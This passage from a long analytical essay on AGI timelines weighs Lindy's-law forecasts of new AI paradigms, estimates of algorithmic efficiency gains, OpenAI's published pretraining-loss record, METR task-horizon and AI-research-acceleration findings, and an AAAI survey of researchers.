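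This history is encouraging for people who expect new hardware to matter. An idea that performs badly on today's chips may work well on different ones. A fair test in 1995 would have shown that large neural networks were impractical, but that result would have been little help in predicting how well they would work in 2015. Similarly, the slow speed of spiking networks on GPUs is weak evidence against them.

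The same history also explains why new kinds of hardware have trouble getting started. According to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, modern AI chips are designed around matrix multiplication, and each generation fits existing networks more closely. Capsule networks, a design meant to help computers recognize objects from different angles, run reasonably well on conventional processors but very slowly on GPUs. Developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for calculations they know customers will still want when the chip is ready.

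GPUs avoided this problem because gamers had already paid for their development. The Fifth Generation machines had no such customers, and neither does a chip that is useful only for an unproven kind of AI. Neuromorphic chips might find customers among makers of robots and battery-powered devices, who need low power consumption more than they need the largest models.

Nobody knows how many good ideas failed because they didn't suit the hardware of their time. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware, since that hardware usually doesn't exist. The transformer may owe some of its dominance to GPUs, but that doesn't mean there is a better method that would work on a different chip.

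### Why a new paradigm might not take long

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument, but disputes that a long wait follows from it. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. For example, a book that has been in print for 40 years should stay in print for about 40 more.

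The rule sounds like folklore, but Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how it can follow from ordinary probability. Suppose that a paradigm faces the same small chance of replacement at every moment, and call the yearly rate k. The chance that it survives for t years is then

e^(−kt).

We don't know k, so suppose that every value from 0 up to some maximum K is equally likely. Averaging the survival chance over all these values gives

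(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which is very close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. To get the chance that a paradigm already T years old lasts more than t further years, we divide the chance of reaching age T + t by the chance of reaching age T. The unknown K cancels, leaving

T / (T + t).

We have learned that k is probably low, because a paradigm with a high k would most likely have disappeared by now. The paradigm hasn't become any harder to replace in this model.

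Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, which made them 16 and 9 years old in 2026. The formula gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within 3 years, since the chance of no such advance in that time is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. The median wait is 9 years. For an advance as important as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% in about 5 years, and the median wait is 16 years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should put the chance of that advance arriving within 3 to 5 years at 25%, and that is about when many people who expect no new paradigm think AGI will arrive.

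This is a good answer to anyone who treats "it needs a new paradigm" as proof of a long wait. But the formula also gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one as big as deep learning will take more than 48. Alexander calls the law "a useful upper bound", meaning he expects faster progress than it predicts. However, the formula sets no upper bound, and the average wait it implies is infinite.

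### How much depends on the list of milestones

Alexander's list also includes multi-layer networks in 1967, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Applying the same formula to every entry shows how much the answer depends on the size of the advance that AGI needs.

| Next advance as important as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
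|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

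Alexander chose the middle of this range because he thinks AGI will very likely use a neural network, since the brain is one, and because prominent skeptics such as Yann LeCun mostly object to language models, not to deep learning. Someone who thinks training a network by backpropagation is the wrong approach would have to use a row closer to the bottom.

We can also test the formula on past cases. In 1976 multi-layer networks were 9 years old, as the transformer was in 2026, so the formula would have given the same 3, 9 and 27 years. Modern deep learning, the next entry on the list, arrived 34 years later. In 2016 deep learning was 6 years old, and the formula would have predicted a median wait of 6 more years for something comparable. The transformer appeared the following year. The formula would have given about a 21% chance of a wait of at least 34 years in the first case and a 14% chance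 of a wait of a year or less in the second. Neither result refutes it, but its predictions are so broad that even half a dozen milestones could hardly do so.

The list is also a matter of judgment. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010, although that period includes the work on backpropagation and convolutional networks that AlexNet depended on. Adding an entry for 1989 would split a 43-year gap into gaps of 22 and 21 years.

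### When the rule applies

The physicist Carlton Caves examines the same formula in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), calling it Gott's rule after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott argued that we should not expect to be seeing something at a special moment in its life, so we are as likely to be in the first half as in the second. Alexander makes a similar argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), where he imagines walking past a geyser and using the time of its last eruption to guess when it will next erupt.

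Caves shows that Gott's argument works only if we don't know how old the thing is. Once we know its age, the prediction depends entirely on what we already believed about how long such things last. He thinks Gott's rule is suitable only when nothing else indicates a time scale. In 1996, for example, the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while treating them as one of 30 equally good clubs gave 26%. They won in 2005.

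Caves's objection does not apply to Ord's derivation, which starts from an explicit belief about k. But the derivation leads to the same conclusion, since better information about k would replace the guess that every value is equally likely. People know some things about AI research, such as the number of researchers, their funding and how long it takes to train a model. Alexander agrees that a forecaster who understands the process should use that knowledge, and recommends Lindy's law only for people who consider AI progress a complete mystery. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he wonders what the formula's probability distribution could mean for AI. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, thinks nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world.

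### Whether one more paradigm would be enough

The formula estimates when another advance of a given size will arrive, but that advance may not be the last one needed. Every advance on Alexander's list was a major step, and researchers still found important abilities missing afterward. One new design might provide everything LeCun thinks is missing, or each ability might require its own discovery.

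Under Ord's assumptions, the chance of two advances within t years is the square of the chance of one. If AGI needs two more advances as important as the transformer, there is a 25% chance that both will come within 9 years and a 50% chance within about 22. There is still a 25% chance that the second will take more than 58 years. Someone who thinks two such discoveries are necessary can therefore expect AGI much later than Alexander's figures suggest, without disputing his method.

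Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He thinks companies ignore new paradigms because more computation still improves results under the present one. If that stopped, he expects they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and progress would resume where it had left off. On this view, the transformer has lasted mainly because it works, so its long use is little evidence of how hard it would be to find a successor.

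The first half of this seems right, and it fits companies' reluctance to try radical designs at scale. But a few months is very optimistic. Critics of neural networks relied for years on Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof about single-layer networks. Networks with more layers already existed but took decades to become practical because nobody had the chips or the data. Today's companies have far more of both, but a plausible proposal that nobody has tested beyond a few billion weights might take several attempts to get right, or might not work at all.

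### Whether existing data centers shorten the lag

A successful new paradigm would probably spread faster than the transformer did. Alexander argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies would not have to do again. Even at 20% utilization, the largest known data center has enough computing power to repeat GPT-3's training in under 20 minutes. In practice no one could divide the job among so many chips, but a company with a promising algorithm could test it at a scale that was out of reach in 2017.

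However, GPT-3 was available to developers by mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Developers spent part of that time learning to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, a step Alexander lists as a separate advance in 2022. A new kind of network would probably need similar work, and existing data centers would help with only some of it. If the network learned from robots or video instead of text, someone might also have to collect the data.

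The shorter lag also depends on the new algorithm running well on GPUs. An algorithm that needed analog or neuromorphic chips would gain little from data centers built around GPUs. Its developers would have to wait for factories to make those chips, as was the case with most earlier chips, and compete for money with methods that already worked.

### Whether new ideas are running out

Dettmers gives a reason to expect longer waits. He argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources, partly because nearly every new idea refines an existing one as the field grows. A refinement can improve on the earlier idea only a little, while two independent ideas can have a far larger effect together than either has alone. He compares AI with theoretical physics, where a leading physicist told him that researchers can choose only between minor refinements and unconventional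 ideas of no clear importance. In AI, he says, state-space models and transformers look very different but address the same problem, so he expects minimal gains from replacing one with the other.

Gundlach and colleagues measured only small gains from most single changes, which partly supports him. But the transformer would have looked like a refinement in 2017. Researchers had been adding attention to older networks for translation since 2014, and the Google team kept the attention and removed the rest. In the Gundlach study, this change brought the largest gain of any. How closely a new idea is related to an earlier one therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it will add.

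There is better evidence that ideas become harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. Dettmers could fairly cite this, but it also shows that a growing field can sustain progress. Research effort grew by about 7% a year, and the number of transistors kept doubling roughly every two years for four decades.

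Alexander and Dettmers therefore agree on more than it seems. Alexander also thinks that discoveries may get harder, but he expects the growing number of researchers to make up for it. He writes that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier scientific field, and he expects still faster growth in effort as AI contributes more. Ord's mathematics shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. If the yearly chance of a discovery changes as a power of the time since the last one, and b is that power, the chance of waiting more than t further years becomes

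(T / (T + t))^(b + 1).

The table applies this to an advance as important as the transformer, with T = 9.

| Yearly chance of a discovery | b | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of time | −0.5 | 7 years | 27 years | 135 years |
| Stays constant | 0 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Rises in proportion to time | 1 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 9 years |

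If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research effort, the top row is closer to the truth, and the median wait is three times as long as Alexander's. If effort grows faster, the bottom row is closer, and a wait of more than 9 years is fairly unlikely. AI research has grown rapidly since 2017, which makes the bottom row more plausible than the top row for the next few years.

Companies can't keep multiplying the number of human researchers for decades, so later growth in research effort would have to come mostly from AI, which already does part of the work. Dettmers doubts that this would help much, because he considers the transformer nearly optimal and so thinks even a superintelligence would face the same diminishing returns. But his argument about moving data concerns only how efficiently a chip can run a network. It doesn't rule out a different network that learns more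 from the same data, as children seem to do.

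## How fast software is improving, and what current AI still lacks

Advances as large as the transformer are rare, but researchers constantly make smaller improvements to AI software. They usually measure this progress by how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same performance. The rate matters whether or not AGI requires a new paradigm, since more efficient training also lets researchers test unusual ideas with less computation.

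### Putting a number on progress

The simplest way to measure software progress is to compare an old model with a newer one. Epoch AI compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 that took about the same amount of computation to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Epoch AI estimated how much more computation the older methods would have needed to reach that score, and from this calculated an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

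Researchers can also analyze many systems at once, as Anson Ho and colleagues did in the statistical study of language models mentioned earlier. They found that the computation needed to reach a given pretraining loss had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, often rounded to 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), a later analysis by Ho and colleagues, puts many tests on one scale and estimates a factor of about 6 a year.

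Whether the factor is 3 or 6 makes a large difference within a few years. Genewein and colleagues used 3 to estimate yearly growth in effective compute (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25). Only that last factor varies in the table.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 times | 24,000 times |
| 3 times | 11.25 times | 180,000 times |
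| 6 times | 22.5 times | 5.8 million times |
| 10 times | 37.5 times | 74 million times |

Epoch AI's best guess is that all stages of training together improve tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold, so the bottom row is not an extreme case.

### What the number measures

Published estimates of how fast software is improving run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare. They also have to make strong assumptions. One study that Epoch AI reviews assumed that all companies had equally good software on any given date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The estimates also leave out most of the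 progress in reinforcement learning.

Even an accurate figure may not measure improvements in model design alone. At 10 times a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two transformers with fairly similar designs. Epoch AI attributes the gains to better data and a few scale-dependent improvements. Some of the data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the computation.

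Distillation trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, so someone has to train the larger model first. It makes an achievement much cheaper to repeat but does far less to make the next one possible. Steven Byrnes makes a related complaint that estimates which seem to agree may describe different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running one. Forecasting when someone will first build AGI requires an estimate of how fast software is making new achievements possible, which is probably slower than the rate at which it makes old ones cheaper to repeat.

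A public contest provides a cleaner measurement, though only for small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, cites two analyses of the progress since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that the FLOP needed have fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. We would expect such a low figure if the biggest improvements mainly help large models.

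If that is so, progress might slow down once companies stopped adding chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the possible slowdown with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. To find the gain without extra chips, it would have to train a smaller version of the new model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

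Davidson concludes that the distortion is small when a company compares models only a year or so apart. That seems right for his example, but only the companies have the real numbers, which he asks them to publish.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a kind of data that companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. He thinks most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so he sees progress in prediction as the thing to watch.

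Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens across the sample. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

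The scores in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score back into a typical probability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

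Most of the recent fall in loss happened within a few months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Closing the gap of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the mathematics model would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new one.

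Ordinary scaling would have produced the opposite pattern. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the transformer's remaining avoidable loss, so each successive increase reduces the loss by less. If the data are right, something besides a steady increase in computation must have changed. Pachocki suggests that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI brought to mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

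The shape of the curve is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the code sample is small and that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts there is one. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and a curve not corrected for this would hide some of the progress before 2026. That could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but it could not cause a fall among models that all use the new tokens.

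Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an acceleration of 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend lines are fitted. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had never flattened as much as OpenAI's.

### Why loss and ability came apart

By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction in December 2025 than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, though anyone who used both would find GPT-5.2 more capable. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models.

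Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point with his own company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He is responding to a proposal by Pachocki that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they have adequate safeguards. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning and is easy to manipulate, and that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

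The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell quickly but the public indexes kept to their earlier trends. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the best models' scores rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and nearly 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in this index, or in its own, to match the break in loss. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that progress on this can raise test scores while loss stays the same. If so, OpenAI improved its models' use of long answers before 2026 and their loss afterward.

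The indexes also show an earlier change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several growth curves on four measures of ability by checking how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. On three of the measures, scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in 2024, then rose 2 to 3 times as fast as before. All three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not been training their models to work that way.

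Together, these records are fairly strong evidence that the current paradigm was not exhausted. OpenAI's flat curve gave some support to the view that pretraining had stalled in 2024. Progress came mainly from reinforcement learning for two years, and then pretraining, the oldest part of the paradigm, began to improve again.

### How little computation some models took

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both figures are right, those Claude models used at most five times as much computation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

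Outsiders had guessed that Anthropic used much more computation to train its models. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that people generally overestimate how much the company uses, and that he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If outsiders have overestimated other companies too, Epoch AI's estimate that training computation grows fivefold each year is too high, and better algorithms account for more of the recent progress than most studies conclude.

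The disclosed figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread. But Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The figure excludes the experiments that led up to each model's final training. A company that uses a lot of compute on experiments can end up with a training recipe that needs little, so total demand for chips may be growing much faster than the size of a single run.

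Even so, the disclosure weakens Dettmers's argument that steady progress requires exponentially more computation. Several generations of Claude improved with comparatively little computation, and they still used the transformer architecture.

### Long tasks

Unless a weakness of current AI systems persists as they improve, it isn't evidence that AGI needs a new paradigm. The clearest change has been in their ability to complete long tasks.

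METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, though an AI model may finish much sooner. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed experts on a collection of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, reaching about one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

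Claude Opus 4.5 followed nine months later with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). At that rate, the horizon doubles about every four months. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, but with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still growing fast but are getting harder to measure.

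Succeeding half the time on tidy tasks is a generous standard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from such tests with those OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

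Naam makes a good case that the charts overstate how much real work a model can do alone. A 14-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days of dependable work. But in about three years, models with the same basic design have gone from minutes to many hours on the same kind of task, so it would be hard to argue that length alone puts a task beyond what this design can do.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and planning

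Language models did very badly at first on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet designed in 2019. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 5% of ARC-AGI-1. At the end of that year, o3, which OpenAI had trained with much more reinforcement learning, solved 76%. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, the best models scored in the low single digits, and leading language models have since reached 70 to 80%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% at first. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in games of this kind. The two figures are not on the same scale, but the improvement over about half a year is clearly very large.

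Each version of the test lasted less time than the one before. Developers probably trained their models on similar puzzles, which makes the scores weaker evidence of general reasoning. The unchanged trend on WeirdML suggests that gains carry over less well to problems nobody has trained for. Still, anyone who said in 2024 that such puzzles required a new paradigm would have been wrong three times.

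Models have also become better at planning. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University gave models simple problems about stacking blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 63%, and o1, an early reasoning model, solved 98%. But o1 solved only 53% when the researchers replaced the usual words with meaningless ones, and only 24% of problems that needed 20 or more steps. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, though less than with earlier models.

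These problems have fixed rules and a checkable goal, which much human planning lacks. Someone who opens a restaurant has to revise the plan for months as suppliers, staff and customers behave unexpectedly, and there is no comparable test for AI. LeCun's claim that language models can't plan is therefore wrong about short, well-defined problems, but remains open for the kind of planning he probably cares about most.

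### Lasting memory and physical work

Continual learning has improved the least. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 did. Developers compensate for frozen weights by letting models keep notes, search old conversations, and read very long texts. This helps a good deal, but it is different from learning through practice. After a year of using a company's accounting system, an employee no longer needs notes on it, but a model still has to read them.

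Leading models also have a limit on how much text they can work with at once, typically around a million tokens. An employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would get through 5 million words, or nearly 7 million tokens, in 250 working days. Developers may raise the limit, and a good summary needs much less space than the original. It is an open question whether that would be enough for AGI, so people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether a new paradigm is necessary.

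AI is improving at physical work, but from a low level. In late 2025 the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest organized mainly by Stanford researchers, asked teams to get a simulated robot through 50 household chores. The organizers supplied 10,000 recorded demonstrations, and the winning team earned about 26% of the available credit. It had adapted a large network already trained on images, text and robot movements, extending the current paradigm to robots. Newer systems probably do better, but the score is far from the near-perfect results that models get in school mathematics. The main shortage is data. A programming model can check thousands of attempts in a minute, but when a real robot drops a plate, someone has to clean up before it can try again.

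### AI in the NanoGPT speedrun

If AI systems could invent better methods themselves, they might soon find an idea that current AI lacks. The NanoGPT speedrun is a good place to look for evidence of this, because every improvement is public and researchers can see who found it.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used Claude Code to sort the records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken straight from existing papers and software sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3-fold, and newly invented ones 1.6-fold. Simple and moderately difficult changes together sped up training 21-fold, and deeper changes contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

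Four of the 77 records list an AI agent as a contributor alongside a person. The agents rewrote low-level programs, adjusted settings, and improved how the GPUs shared work. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contributor had spotted. METR rates all four changes as shallow to moderate, but most recent human records were no deeper, and four cases are too few to show a difference. Nobody knows how many failed attempts came before these four records, or how closely people directed the agents.

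METR then ran its own agents on the problem. Two leading contributors estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to find another 1% of speed, which costs roughly $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR used this estimate to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which people deliver more improvement for the money than the agent does. In runs that cost more than $10,000, the horizons were between zero and $3,000. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found were only statistical noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements but soon stopped producing new ideas. The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of those improvements.

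Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would waste fewer of them. That would make runs cheaper but might not lead to larger improvements. In these tests, agents made small improvements cheaply but were a poor substitute for a researcher with a large budget.

Public records in other fields showed a similar pattern as late as August 2026. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected histories of seven optimization problems, from training an image classifier to playing chess. Agents had a fifth NanoGPT record by then, and one had cut the record time for the image classifier by about 23%, but progress on none of the seven had clearly changed pace. But reports of security holes had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, had 39 in just over seven months, compared with 6 in all of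 2025. Cunningham and Rush suggest several explanations, including that people have spent far more on using AI to look for security holes, and that companies keep their best training methods secret.

### What companies find inside

Companies report using AI to make their own software more efficient. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. It made an important matrix calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with work that raised the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%.

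Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger figure: the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, since a person can write a lot of code without learning anything. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates from a similar figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

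METR studied the effect on Anthropic's models from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the findings.

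Another explanation is that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of pseudonymous posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak at the time to explain that doubling. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The public data fit this explanation at least as well as METR's, and one doubling at each company is much weaker evidence of AI improving itself than two doublings in a row would be.

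### New algorithms and chip designs

AI has made deeper discoveries where a proof can show whether a result is correct. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is one of the most used calculations in engineering. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about n log n steps for n measurements. OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November OpenAI proved that the minimum, in the usual model of these calculations, is about n times the square root of log n, a result Andreas Maier covers in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026).

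For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method might reduce the work by a factor of four or five. But these formulas leave out constant multipliers, and a large one could make the new algorithm slower than the old one on any signal of practical size. The result matters here mainly because AI found a fundamentally different method for a problem that experts had studied for sixty years, which is strong evidence that AI can do more than refine what people have already invented.

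AI has so far worked mostly on parts of chip design. Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, uses reinforcement learning to arrange the blocks of a chip, and Google has used it to shorten the wires in several generations of its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed Google's original comparison of AlphaChip with human designers and conventional software, and Google replied that the critics had not trained the system properly. AlphaEvolve later removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in an upcoming chip. Shorter wires and smaller circuits save energy, but the result is still a conventional digital chip that a factory has to make.

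### Whether AI could find a new paradigm

A new learning paradigm may be harder to test than the Fourier result. A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, while a new kind of network may need a large training run before its advantage shows. Agents can propose a thousand designs in a day, but the available computing power limits how many anyone can test with large training runs.

Researchers who study whether AI progress could feed on itself capture part of the question in a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software would do so faster with each round, even on a fixed number of chips, while if r is below 1, progress would gradually slow. Suppose research effort has grown fourfold a year. With growth rates measured as logarithms, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency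 gives r = 0.79, a sixfold gain gives 1.29, and a tenfold gain gives 1.66. The uncertainty about efficiency is therefore wide enough to put r on either side of 1.

This calculation assumes that the next improvements will resemble past ones, most of which kept the basic design. We can't use it to estimate how many rounds of refinement would lead to a new paradigm, or whether any number would. The best evidence that small experiments can matter more widely is Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights that a human contributed in the third record of the NanoGPT speedrun. It began on a model with 124 million weights, and developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger, such as Kimi K2. Muon is still a refinement of the current paradigm, but none of the first four agent-assisted records introduced anything comparable.

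## Expert surveys and forecasts

People who think AGI is far off often cite a survey published in March 2025 by AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But this question was about methods, not dates, so someone who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2029 and someone who expects no AGI before 2150 could both answer "unlikely".

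### What the AAAI survey shows

AAAI received answers from 475 people. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other physical AI, so the 76% who called success through scaling unlikely are probably a share of a group smaller than 475. The 76% is also a share of respondents, not the probability that scaling will fail. If every respondent had given scaling a 40% chance of success, all of them could have called success unlikely.

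Many of the respondents favored symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules, as the Fifth Generation machines did. When AAAI asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, 61.8% said at least half. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI project, says that models that can solve Olympiad mathematics still fail at simple arithmetic, and that AI should combine neural networks with rule-based reasoning. Rossi may well be right, but IBM, which employs her and published the interview, is developing such combinations and would benefit if she were.

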